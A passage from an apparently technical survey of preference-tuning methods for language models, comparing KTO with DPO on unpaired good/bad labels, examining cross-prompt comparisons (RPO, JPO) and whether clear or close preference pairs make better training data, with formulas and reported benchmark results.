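bad response: loss = w_bad × ( 1 − σ( β × ( z0 − L(x, y) ) ) )

The loss falls when the log-ratio of a good response rises above the reference point, z0, or that of a bad response falls below it. Suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1 and z0 is 2. A good response with a log-ratio of +5 is 3 above the reference point, so σ(0.3) = 0.57 and the loss is 0.43. A bad response with a log-ratio of −5 is 7 below it, so σ(0.7) = 0.67 and the loss is 0.33. Before training, all the log-ratios and z0 are 0, so every response has a loss of 0.50.

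The reference point, z0, is the average log-ratio of the responses that the tuned model would write, which measures how far the model has drifted. If the good response becomes more likely only because the model has drifted as a whole, z0 rises too. At a z0 of 5, the loss on the good response above would return to 0.50. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes the good response.

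Sampling new responses to calculate the reference point, z0, would be slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased. They treat z0 as a constant during training, so the model cannot lower its loss by moving z0 directly.

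The two weights compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the good examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, each good example would get 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. This recommendation slightly favours gains over losses, the opposite of what Kahneman and Tversky found in people. Ethayarajh's team suggests reversing the balance for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more.

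KTO's loss also flattens out at both ends. An example's effect on the model is proportional to σ × (1 − σ), which is 0.25 at the reference point. If β is 0.1, this falls to 0.045 when the log-ratio is 30 above or below the reference point, and to 0.007 when it is 50 away. A good response far above the reference point needs no more training, but a good response far below it also has almost no effect, even though the model is getting it badly wrong. DPO instead pushes hardest on the pairs that the model orders most wrongly.

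Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects KTO from mislabelled examples, since a response labelled "good" that the model finds very hard to learn may well be a bad one. But KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. They suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this risk.

They also trained a version with a logarithmic loss, which keeps adjusting the model to fit examples it fits badly, and its score on the school-maths test GSM8K fell from 53.5 to 42.5. Binary Classifier Optimization, a rival method for single ratings, nevertheless uses a logarithmic loss. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that this loss is attractive because it is provably an upper bound on the DPO loss, so reducing it also limits the DPO loss, without any pairs.

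### KTO against DPO on the same data

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the methods across model sizes using a combination of HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They trained the DPO models on the pairs and, for KTO, split each pair into one good and one bad example. They then used GPT-4 to compare the tuned models' responses with the example answers that SFT would have imitated.

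After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO on all seven models, which ranged from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO did better on the three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models. Models trained with DPO without SFT tended to produce long, rambling responses and to invent further turns of the conversation.

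In a separate test, the team started with a version of Mistral-7B that had already been through SFT and trained it for one pass on UltraFeedback. One KTO run used both responses from each pair, and another used only one response per prompt, which halved the data.

| Training | School maths (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Multilingual questions (TydiQA) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
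| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO, both responses | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

On two other tests, of general knowledge and coding, DPO and both versions of KTO were within a point of each other.

Splitting n pairs gives 2n examples, so at the same batch size KTO updates the model twice as often as DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues used batches of 32 throughout, which probably gave KTO this advantage in the main comparison. *Humanline* (2025) describes a later comparison that doubles KTO's batch size for this reason. The half-size run, with one response per prompt, also removes the advantage, yet KTO still led DPO by 10 points on GSM8K. Ethayarajh and colleagues also generally used DPO's default learning rate for both methods, although they found that KTO works best at two to ten times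 DPO's rate.

### Removing the partners

Splitting pairs produces equal numbers of good and bad examples, which might still have helped KTO. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded increasing shares of the good examples before training Llama-7B. Even with 90% removed, leaving one good example for every ten bad ones, KTO outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. In that run, each good example had a weight of 13.33, and KTO used 55% as many responses as DPO.

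They then trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant with only one response per prompt. This cut the data by 72%, because many OpenAssistant prompts have several responses. According to GPT-4, the model beat the dataset's example answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the responses and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were about 3.6 points, so the three results aren't clearly different.

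Human judges saw a larger difference. In 214 comparisons for each model, KTO with all the responses beat the example answers 72.9% of the time, while DPO beat them 62.1% of the time, a statistically significant gap. The team did not report a human evaluation of the model trained on one response per prompt.

### Split pairs are not single ratings

All the labels in these experiments came from comparisons. A "good" response was one that had beaten another response to the same prompt. Discarding the loser removes its text from the training data, but the winner's label still contains the result of the comparison.

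Unlike ratings made by splitting pairs, real single ratings also depend on the prompt. Easy questions will get mostly thumbs-up and very hard ones mostly thumbs-down. Even the best answer the model could have given to a hard question may get a thumbs-down, and KTO will still make that answer less likely. Split pairs hardly have this problem, since each prompt comes with one good and one bad example. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that their OpenAssistant run with one response per prompt represents naturally unpaired data. Their argument holds for the texts, which people wrote independently of each other, but not for the labels.

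Correctness labels are closer to real single ratings. In *PIPA*, Wang, Li and Liu (2025) used a maths dataset in which every solution is marked right or wrong, with more wrong than right. They made pairs by matching each right solution with a wrong one for the same problem, and discarded the leftover wrong solutions. They trained with KTO on the matched solutions as separate examples and, in another run, on the full dataset.

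| Training | GSM8K, DeepSeek | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, DeepSeek | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, matched solutions | 68.4 | 67.2 | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| KTO, matched solutions | 76.7 | 62.5 | 47.4 | 46.5 |
| KTO, all solutions | 76.0 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 47.1 |

KTO did better than DPO with the DeepSeek model and worse with the Qwen model. The solutions came from DeepSeek-based models, so they were probably closer to what the DeepSeek model would have written itself. KTO's main attraction is that it can use unmatched responses, but adding the leftover wrong solutions, which DPO could not use, changed its scores by only −0.7 to +2.0 points.

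The experiment still has several solutions to each problem, and a program can check them without error. None of the experiments in this section trains a model on ratings that human users gave to one response at a time. They also don't measure how much time single ratings save annotators, because the single labels for opinions came from existing comparisons. If annotators spend most of their time reading, rating one response should be faster than comparing two, but how much faster is an open question.

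### What KTO assumes about the share of bad responses

Wang, Li and Liu also offer an explanation of how DPO and KTO differ. They treat both as ways to estimate how likely a response is, given that it is good, and show that both assume bad responses are distributed like the reference model's output. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a particular response is good is then:

P(good) = σ( L(x, y) − log( share of bad responses / share of good responses ) )

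The shares are those for the given prompt. DPO assumes that they are equal, which is true of paired data. KTO replaces this formula's logarithm, which reflects the prompt's difficulty, with z0, which measures the model's drift. When β is 1 and z0 is 2, KTO therefore assumes that 88% of responses to the prompt are bad, whatever the dataset contains.

PIPA replaces this assumption by learning the shares from the labels, using an extra output of the same network. Both versions of PIPA beat KTO on both tests with both models, by 0.7 to 11.3 points on the matched solutions. When the team fixed the share of good responses at one half, one version's score fell from 78.2 to 73.5 on GSM8K and from 51.8 to 47.9 on the harder MATH test. This suggests that single ratings become more useful when the method accounts for how hard each prompt is. PIPA also uses a logarithmic loss, so the flattening in KTO's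 loss is evidently not essential.

### When DPO should do better

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for data already labeled as good or bad, especially when one label is much more common. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to do better if the labels are clean and consistent, and KTO if they are noisy or contradictory.

Suppose annotators give contradictory labels, with 60% preferring response A and 40% preferring B, and β is 0.1. DPO's ideal solution multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by (0.6 / 0.4)^10, or about 58. If the reference model was more than 58 times as likely to write B, the tuned model will still favour B, against the majority. With a 51% majority, the factor is only 1.5. KTO with equal weights always makes A more likely relative to B, however small the majority. The team acknowledges that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with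 many theories of fairness.

This is a prediction from theory, which the team did not test by varying the noise in a dataset. They used it to explain why KTO had done well on public data, and even attributed KTO's lead on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, to noisy labels.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had a different aim but provides a useful check. It tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. It tested DPO, KTO and APO-zero-unpaired, which is essentially KTO with the reference point fixed at zero. Both unpaired methods trained on split pairs. The table gives the average change in score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, over 18 passes through the data. The two numbers are for the June and August 2024 versions of the test.

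| Responses in each pair | DPO | KTO | APO-zero-unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from other models, ranked by a judge | −0.7 / +2.9 | −2.7 / +1.3 | −3.7 / +0.7 |
| Two from Llama itself, ranked by a judge | +0.6 / +2.7 | +1.3 / +2.7 | +1.3 / +3.9 |
| Llama's response and GPT-4-turbo's light revision of it | −1.7 / +2.8 | +1.5 / +4.1 | −1.5 / +1.1 |
| Llama's response and a new one from GPT-4-turbo | −6.9 / −4.4 | −4.7 / −1.2 | −4.6 / +0.5 |

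Of the two unpaired losses, KTO does better on the responses from other models and on the revisions, while APO-zero-unpaired does better on the other two datasets, though only barely in June. KTO took 40% to 54% longer to train because it has to estimate the reference point.

The results don't fit the rule about noise well. KTO beat DPO on the third dataset, even though its labels should be among the cleanest, since a light revision by a much stronger model is probably better than the original. DPO beat KTO on the first dataset, which uses UltraFeedback's own responses and labels. However, nobody measured the noise in any of the four datasets, and the team used the same learning rate for every loss, which was 1/25 of the rate Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO on a model this size.

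D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose instead that the outcome depends on whether the good responses are better than what the model would write anyway. KTO is built to make good responses more likely, which can harm a model that already writes better ones. About 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This could explain why KTO beat DPO on UltraFeedback when Ethayarajh and colleagues started from a weaker model, but lost to it here. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, also found KTO ahead of DPO on every benchmark except one of general knowledge, but they too trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback. Their result supports the original finding but doesn't show that it holds for stronger models.

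If this explanation is right, a response that deserved a thumbs-up from users of an older model may be a poor training example for a newer model.

### Tests on newer models

In one recent result, training on single ratings appears to work better than training on a far larger collection of pairs. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapted KTO to LLaDA, a model that writes by filling in masked words in parallel instead of from left to right. The exact probability of a response is too hard to compute in such a model, so their method, ELBO-KTO, estimates a lower bound instead. The reference point is the average log-ratio in the batch.

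After training on about 13,500 labelled responses from kto-mix-14k, ELBO-KTO beat the original LLaDA 65.9% of the time. LLaDA-1.5, which other researchers had tuned on about 350,000 pairs, won 57.2% of the time on the same prompts. Jindal and colleagues say the comparison is not like-for-like because the two models learned from different data. ELBO-KTO also had a considerable advantage because the test prompts came from the dataset it was trained on. When they trained ELBO-KTO on UltraFeedback and tested both models there, the gap was smaller, with ELBO-KTO at 62.3% and LLaDA-1.5 at 60.3%. They still suggest that single ratings can be more sample-efficient than pairs, but both of their datasets came from pairs, and they did not train a paired method on either one.

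In a more informative test, on unbalanced data, removing good examples hurt ELBO-KTO much more than removing bad ones, even with adjusted weights. Weighting alone may therefore not make up for the missing good examples when a builder has plenty of complaints and little praise.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison of DPO and KTO. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on responses to GSM8K problems, using the same software and settings. At 0.5 billion parameters, KTO got 33.8% of test problems right and DPO got 34.0%. KTO was slightly ahead at 1.5 billion, with 51.2% against 49.1%. It was also slightly ahead at 3 billion, but both models there mostly failed to follow the required answer format. At 7 billion, DPO led by 83.9% to 80.2%.

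Li also ran 20 variants of DPO, including KTO, five times each on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. None was significantly better than DPO. On a harder maths test that the models had not trained for, the five main methods scored within about half a point of each other. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may have worsened KTO's results.

Results on code are just as close. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO training on pairs of passing and failing programs with KTO training on individual programs from the same pool, where a program counts as good if it passes its tests. KTO did better on five of the seven reported scores and DPO on two, never by more than 1.2 points.

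KTO has had clearer success with search agents, models that look up information on the web over many steps. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B. They labelled a whole search as good if it was complete and its answer was based on the evidence found, and as bad if, for example, the agent gave a wrong answer, ran out of time or kept searching after it had enough evidence. KTO produced a better and more stable model than DPO trained on pairs from the same pool, and the team used KTO for the final agents. They caution that this compares two complete training recipes, since turning the searches into pairs changes the data as well as the loss.

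## Comparing answers to different prompts

KTO does away with comparisons. A milder change is to keep them but let the two responses answer different prompts, and the annotator decides which response does a better job on its own prompt. This allows many more comparisons. One response to each of 10,000 prompts gives no ordinary preference pairs, but about 50 million cross-prompt ones. The developer also no longer needs a second response to every prompt, which can be hard to get in a language with few speakers.

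Ordinary DPO mishandles comparisons between answers to different prompts because the prompt term in its formula cancels only when both answers share a prompt. It also isn't obvious that people can sensibly say whether a chili recipe is better than advice about an itchy dog.

### Larger gaps, fewer labelling errors

Sun and colleagues argue that labels should actually be more accurate when the prompts differ. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a correct label rises with the reward gap, but here it also depends on the annotator's skill, k:

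P(correct) = σ( k × |reward gap| )

At k = 0 the annotator is guessing, and at very high k almost every label is correct. Two responses a model samples for the same prompt are often about equally good. The gap in quality is typically wider between responses to different prompts, because the model also handles some prompts better than others.

Suppose that rewards follow a bell curve around each prompt's average, that k is 1, and that the gap between two responses to the same prompt has a variance of 1. Annotators then label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Now suppose that the prompts' averages vary as much as the responses to a single prompt do. The gap between responses to different prompts has a variance of 2, and the share of correct labels rises to 72.5%. To gain as much on ordinary pairs, the annotators' skill would have to rise by 41%. (Sun and colleagues attach the 67.5% to a variance of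 1 in the rewards themselves, but by their own formula it belongs to a variance of 1 in the gap.)

Cross-prompt labels are provably at least as accurate on average as same-prompt labels if two conditions hold. The rewards for each prompt must follow a distribution with the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, though the average and spread can differ between prompts. Labeling accuracy must also rise with the gap between the two answers' rewards, but more and more slowly as the gap grows.

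The proof treats averages and spreads separately. If two prompts have different average rewards, the gaps between their responses are no longer centred on zero, which makes large gaps more common. Different spreads also tend to widen the gaps. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 for one prompt and 3 for another, gaps between responses to the same prompt have standard deviations of 1.41 and 4.24, which average 2.83. Gaps between responses to different prompts have a standard deviation of 3.16. Widening an already large gap adds little accuracy, so two medium-sized gaps also give more accuracy in total than a small one and a large one.

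How much accuracy this adds depends on how much prompts really differ. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured this in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two predecessors of the Nvidia dataset HelpSteer3-Preference. Differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings and almost none of it in HelpSteer2's. In the bell-curve example, a 26% share would raise accuracy from 67.5% to only about 70%.

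The theorem also assumes that annotators are as good at comparing responses to different prompts as responses to the same prompt. There is some empirical evidence on whether they are.

### What annotators do with two prompts

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected both kinds of comparison for summaries of Reddit posts and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Crowd workers made 2,000 comparisons, with two workers judging each, and could call the responses equal. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) made about 50,000 more. The team gave it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed.

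In one example, annotators compared responses to two different prompts. Each response had lost to another response to its own prompt, and the ordinary labels recorded only those losses. One answered a question about why a dog without fleas was scratching by suggesting dry skin and a bath. The other answered a request for a chili recipe by saying that the model had no experience of cooking. Annotators preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

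When annotators compared responses to different prompts, they had a clear preference in 71% of cases where both responses had won their own pairs or both had lost. When one response had won and the other had lost, annotators preferred the loser in 19% of cases and called the two equal in 28%, so they did not prefer the winner in 48% of cases (figures are rounded).

Bansal and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. A simpler explanation may be that the annotators apply the same standards throughout. A response can win its own pair because the alternative was terrible, then lose to the weaker of two good responses to another prompt.

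Agreement between annotators is a better test of the theorem. If skill stayed the same, the larger gaps between responses to different prompts should lead to more agreement. The opposite happened:

| Who was compared | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Two people, helpfulness | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| People and ChatGPT, summaries | 63% | 60% |
| People and ChatGPT, helpfulness | 72% | 71% |

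Only the seven-point drop for summaries looks too large to be chance. If the 2,000 human comparisons were spread evenly over the two datasets and the two kinds of comparison, each figure for two people has a margin of error of about four points. Still, there is no sign of the predicted increase, either in these figures or in ChatGPT's ties. For summaries, ChatGPT had a clear preference in 65% of cross-prompt comparisons and 61% of ordinary ones, but for helpfulness it had one in 66% of cross-prompt comparisons and 73% of ordinary ones.

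Agreement fell most for summaries, which is a little surprising because every prompt sets the same task. This may be because annotators had to read two Reddit posts instead of one. The extra reading would also make cross-prompt labels more expensive, since annotators seem to spend most of their time reading.

Some prompts may be too different for their responses to be compared. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a question about cooking fried rice and another about stealing a neighbour's wifi. An annotator could easily judge the requests instead of the responses. They suggest comparing responses only when the prompts are reasonably similar.

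### Contrasts weighted by similarity

*Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into the training loss. The method, RPO, needs no new labels. It compares every chosen response in a small batch of ordinary preference pairs with every rejected one, including those for other prompts. A batch of eight pairs gives 64 comparisons, of which DPO would use only the eight that share a prompt.

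For the chosen response to prompt i and the rejected response to prompt j, the score and loss are:

score(i, j) = w(i, j) × β × ( L(x_i, chosen_i) − L(x_j, rejected_j) )

loss = average of −log σ( score(i, j) ) over all i and j

L is the same log-ratio as in DPO. The weight w depends on how similar the two prompts are:

w(i, j) = e^( −d(i, j) / τ ), divided by the total for all the rejected responses in the batch

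A separate small model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so it is 0 for identical prompts and about 1 for unrelated ones. The setting τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and a batch contains eight prompts. One of them has a closely related prompt at a distance of 0.2 and six unrelated prompts at a distance of 1. The comparison within the prompt gets a weight of 0.40, the one with the related prompt gets 0.27, and those with unrelated prompts get about 0.05 each, which together is still a third of the weight.

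To find out whether similarity mattered, Yin and colleagues tried different weights with Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the tuned models' responses with the chosen responses in the dataset:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.3% |
| All comparisons weighted equally | 68.4% |
| 80% of the weight on the shared prompt, the rest spread equally | 69.9% |
| Weighted by similarity, with the original pairs split up | 75.0% |
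| Weighted by similarity, with the original pairs intact | 78.5% |

Yin and colleagues added comparisons between responses to different prompts. The resulting model was slightly worse than one trained with DPO when they ignored how similar the prompts were, but better when they weighted the comparisons by similarity. They conclude that only responses to related prompts are useful to compare.

However, each win rate comes from only 256 comparisons. Equal weighting lost to DPO by ten responses and the best version of RPO beat DPO by 16, so neither difference is conclusive. RPO's advantage over DPO is more convincing across models. With the original pairs intact, RPO also led by 5.1 points on LLaMA2-7B and 9.4 points on LLaMA2-13B, and the three differences together are unlikely to be chance. On summaries, where the team tested only Mistral-7B, RPO led DPO by about one point. RPO beat KTO by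 only about one point on the two LLaMA models, but by 17 points on Mistral-7B.

Unrelated prompts might also not help because RPO ignores the prompt terms that don't cancel. Yin and colleagues assume these terms are similar for similar prompts and rely on the weights to reduce the error for the rest, which they list as a limitation. Comparisons between unrelated prompts may therefore fail because the formula is wrong for them, even if the preferences are informative.

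The labels may also be wrong. RPO assumes that every chosen response is better than every rejected response to another prompt, but no annotator has checked this. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, annotators did not judge the chosen response better in almost half of such comparisons.

It is also unclear how much of RPO's gain comes from related prompts. All the log-ratios are 0 when training starts, so with equal weights, the 64 comparisons together push the model in exactly the same direction as DPO's eight, making every chosen response more likely and every rejected one less likely. The methods diverge only as the log-ratios grow. Because the weight multiplies β, RPO then behaves partly like DPO with a lower β. DPO's win rate rose from 58.6% to 72.3% as β fell from 0.8 to 0.1. The team did not try lower values, and they did not report a run that assigned the similarity weights to random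 prompts, which would have isolated the effect of similarity.

RPO's win rate rose from 71.5% with batches of two pairs per processor to 78.5% with batches of eight. Yin and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger number of comparisons. But HH-RLHF covers many subjects, so a batch of eight will rarely contain two closely related prompts unless someone groups them deliberately.

### A loss that includes the prompt

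Bansal and colleagues took a different approach to the missing prompt term. Their loss, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), uses the probability that the model would write the prompt as well as the response:

J(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / p_ref(x, y) )

loss = −log σ( β × J(chosen prompt and response) − β × J(rejected prompt and response) )

The probability of writing both texts is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt. Taking logarithms gives:

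J(x, y) = L(x, y) + log( p(x) / p_ref(x) )

If the two responses share a prompt, the last term is the same for both and cancels, leaving the ordinary DPO loss; otherwise it remains. Bansal and colleagues describe this term as a correction factor, and it can replace the missing β × log Z(x). If a model could choose its prompts as well as its responses, the best such model would scale the probability of each combination of prompt and response according to its reward, then divide by a single constant for all prompts, which cancels in every comparison.

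In the earlier example with invented numbers, the DPO formula gave the response to prompt 1 an 88% chance of winning when the correct figure was 27%. If the two prompts are equally likely at the start, the ideal JPO model gives the correct 27%, but only by making prompt 2 about 20 times as likely as prompt 1. Changing how likely the prompts are is useless in a chatbot, because users write the prompts. It also means training can reduce the loss without improving any responses.

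In practice JPO did well. The team tuned Mistral-7B and had ChatGPT compare its responses to 500 test prompts with the dataset's reference responses. The win rates below are averages over three sampling temperatures:

| Training | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO, ordinary pairs | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO, ordinary and cross-prompt pairs, twice the data | 72.9% | 75.0% |
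| JPO, half of each, same size as for DPO | 71.9% | not tested |
| JPO, cross-prompt pairs only | 71.7% | not tested |

With twice as many comparisons as DPO, JPO led by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on helpfulness. With the same number, it still led by 4.2 points on summaries, so most of that gain did not depend on having more data. JPO treats ordinary pairs exactly as DPO does, so the cross-prompt comparisons must account for the difference. These comparisons also required only one response per prompt.

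On summaries, KTO came within 1.5 points of JPO's best result without any cross-prompt labels, so most of JPO's advantage over DPO there may reflect a weak result for DPO. On helpfulness, JPO beat KTO by 3.5 points, but the team did not compare the two methods on equal amounts of data.

ChatGPT both labelled the training data and judged the results. This doesn't obviously favour JPO, because DPO and KTO also used ChatGPT's labels, but a model trained on twice as many labels may learn more of ChatGPT's preferences. The team did not report human judgements of the tuned models.

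More cross-prompt data soon stopped helping. At a temperature close to zero, JPO's win rate on summaries was 42.4% with 100 comparisons, below the SFT model's 46.6%. It reached 71.7% with 9,000 comparisons, but changed by no more than a percentage point between 4,000 and 9,000. Although the number of possible cross-prompt pairs is enormous, this experiment gives little reason to label more than a few thousand for a single, narrow task. The team trained only a small set of added weights, and training the whole model might have kept benefiting from more data.

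Bansal and colleagues also tried JPO on UltraFeedback without collecting new labels. As in RPO, they paired chosen responses with rejected responses to other prompts and assumed the chosen response in each pair was better. JPO beat DPO by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, a broad test of instruction following. But they tried three learning rates for JPO and used a published recipe for DPO, which could explain such a small difference.

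### Better answers or easier prompts?

A large gap in quality between responses to different prompts may show only that one prompt was easier. This information doesn't help a model choose between two answers to the same prompt, which is what it has to do when it is used.

In the bell-curve example, when prompts vary as much as responses do, 72.5% of cross-prompt labels are correct. But this counts a label as correct even when the favoured response scores higher only because its prompt was easier. If we instead count how often the labels favour the response that is further above the average for its own prompt, they are right only about 65% of the time, slightly less often than the 67.5% for ordinary pairs. The theorem is correct, but it does not by itself show that cross-prompt labels are better for training.

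Sun and colleagues' experiments test the choice that matters, which is between responses to the same prompt. They trained small reward models on 40,000 simulated labels for responses from six language models, using both the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to a new prompt, so having learned which prompts are easy could not help it. Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels still picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt labels.

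To find out why, the team tried different ways of choosing ordinary pairs from ten responses to each prompt. When they used the two middle-ranked responses, ordinary labels often produced a nearly useless reward model, and cross-prompt labels helped a great deal. When they used the best and worst responses, cross-prompt labels helped little but did no obvious harm. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps in quality about as small as those between the middle-ranked responses. This suggests that cross-prompt comparisons are most useful when a developer samples two similar responses from one model, and much less useful when the responses already differ in quality.

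However, the same team also recommends comparing responses with fairly similar rewards, based on another theoretical result. When one response is almost certain to win, a small error in the estimated probability of its winning means a large error in the reward.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight methods for choosing which pairs to label. The study measured how well the reward models ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and which response the models picked. Cross-prompt labels made learning more efficient in most cases. The method that gained most selects pairs with a small predicted gap, whose outcomes are hardest to predict from the current reward model. Larger gaps and fewer labelling errors are therefore a difficult explanation for its gain. Perhaps comparing more varied texts helps.

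The same three researchers ran both studies with much the same method, so this is not an independent replication. Both used a public reward model to supply the labels, and the first added random errors according to the size of the gap in scores. The simulated annotator was therefore as good at comparing answers to different prompts as answers to the same prompt, but the human agreement figures cast doubt on whether people are. If the reward model was trained only on pairs of answers to the same prompt, as most are, its scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

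Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested more directly whether learning the differences between prompts is useful. They trained reward models on HelpSteer, whose annotators rated four responses to each prompt separately. All the models learned how the responses to a prompt differed. Some also learned each prompt's average rating, some learned averages that the researchers had shuffled between prompts, and some learned no averages.

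Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, those that learned no averages ordered 76.1% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and those with the correct averages ordered 75.3% correctly. So in this dataset, information about which prompts had better responses did not help the models choose between answers to the same prompt. The averages did help with choosing across prompts, as developers do when they filter a training set. When the models kept the best 30% of all responses, those with the correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4.

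The result was different on pairs from HelpSteer2, where average ratings hardly vary between prompts. The correct averages raised accuracy on same-prompt pairs from 65.0% to 68.1%, and even shuffled averages raised it to 66.4%. Learning an overall level can evidently help with choices between answers to the same prompt too, though it isn't clear why. The test is indirect, since these models learned from ratings rather than cross-prompt comparisons.

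*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applies cross-prompt pairs to judging generated videos. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail on specific qualities, such as plausible physics. The team then paired passing videos with failing ones, regardless of prompt. They argue that this large and varied set of pairs teaches the reward model general signs of quality instead of rankings within one prompt.

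Pass-or-fail labels were also more consistent. When five annotators judged the same material both ways, they agreed on 77% of pass-or-fail judgements and 55% of direct comparisons. The difference remained after Lian and colleagues corrected for chance agreement. Because each label has the same meaning for every prompt, the labels also avoid RPO's problem of treating the loser of a good pair as a bad response. The approach should suit qualities that annotators can check against a fixed standard. It is less clear how it would work for general helpfulness, where passing an easy question may mean something quite different from passing a hard one.

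## Whether clear or close comparisons teach more

Comparisons between responses to different prompts should have more accurate labels because their reward gaps tend to be wider. With ordinary pairs, where both responses answer the same prompt, a developer can widen the gaps by keeping only pairs in which one response is much better. Researchers disagree about whether this helps, as some have trained better models on clear comparisons and others on near-ties.

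The argument for close comparisons is that their labels contain more information. Almost any reward model will rank a correct, complete answer above gibberish, so a label confirming this changes the model little. If one response is more thorough and the other is easier to read, the label shows how the annotator weighs thoroughness against readability.

Clear comparisons may teach more because their labels are more often right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator comparing two responses with a reward gap of 0.1 has only a 52.5% chance of picking the better one. *Less is More* (2025) argues that errors in a reward model can flip the labels of close pairs, and that these flipped labels shrink the learned parameters, much as opposing votes cancel out. It recommends selecting the pairs with the largest gaps.

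Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, supported the same recommendation with a different argument. They calculated how far the loss on a finite dataset typically lies from the loss expected over all possible data, and found that the two are closer when reward gaps are larger and more consistent. In tests on three open models, filtering the data by gap improved both the reward models and the results of RLHF. But a pair whose outcome everyone can predict teaches a model very little, even though it gives a very stable loss.

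### Easy pairs under a perfect reward model

Earlier studies are hard to compare because they measured gaps with different, imperfect reward models. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming an oracle, a reward model whose scores are correct by definition. They called pairs with large gaps easy and pairs with small gaps hard, and compared the two for training reward models, for DPO, and for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

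Easier pairs consistently produced better results, particularly with smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% of the data often worked as well as or better than training on the full dataset, and took a fifth of the compute.

An ordinary reward model makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, so a developer who uses one to select close pairs also gets many of its mistakes. But close pairs still did worse with an oracle, which makes no mistakes, so reward-model errors can't be the whole reason. The advantage of easy pairs also persisted when the reward estimates were noisy, as they would be in practice. Using only the easiest fifth of pairs reduces training but not labelling, because a developer has to know the gap in every pair before picking them.

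Selecting pairs by gap also changes which responses are in the data. A pair with a large gap tends to have an unusually good chosen response, an unusually bad rejected one, or both, and these cases may not be equally useful.

### How much comes from the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied the two separately. They began by working out which model would minimise the DPO loss on a given dataset:

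p(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) × ( p_chosen(y | x) / p_rejected(y | x) )^(1/β)

Here p_chosen is how often response y appears among the chosen responses to a prompt, and p_rejected is how often it appears among the rejected ones. The symbol ∝ means the results still need scaling so that they sum to 1. The derivation assumes the chosen response in a pair is independent of the rejected one, but it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, p_rejected cancels p_ref, and the ideal model writes responses like the chosen ones.

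The formula gives both kinds of response equal weight, since halving p_rejected has the same effect as doubling p_chosen. Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen responses matter more because bad responses rarely appear among them, so the ratio for a bad response is usually small whichever bad responses make up the rejected set. Once chosen and rejected responses are clearly different, making the rejected ones worse should change little.

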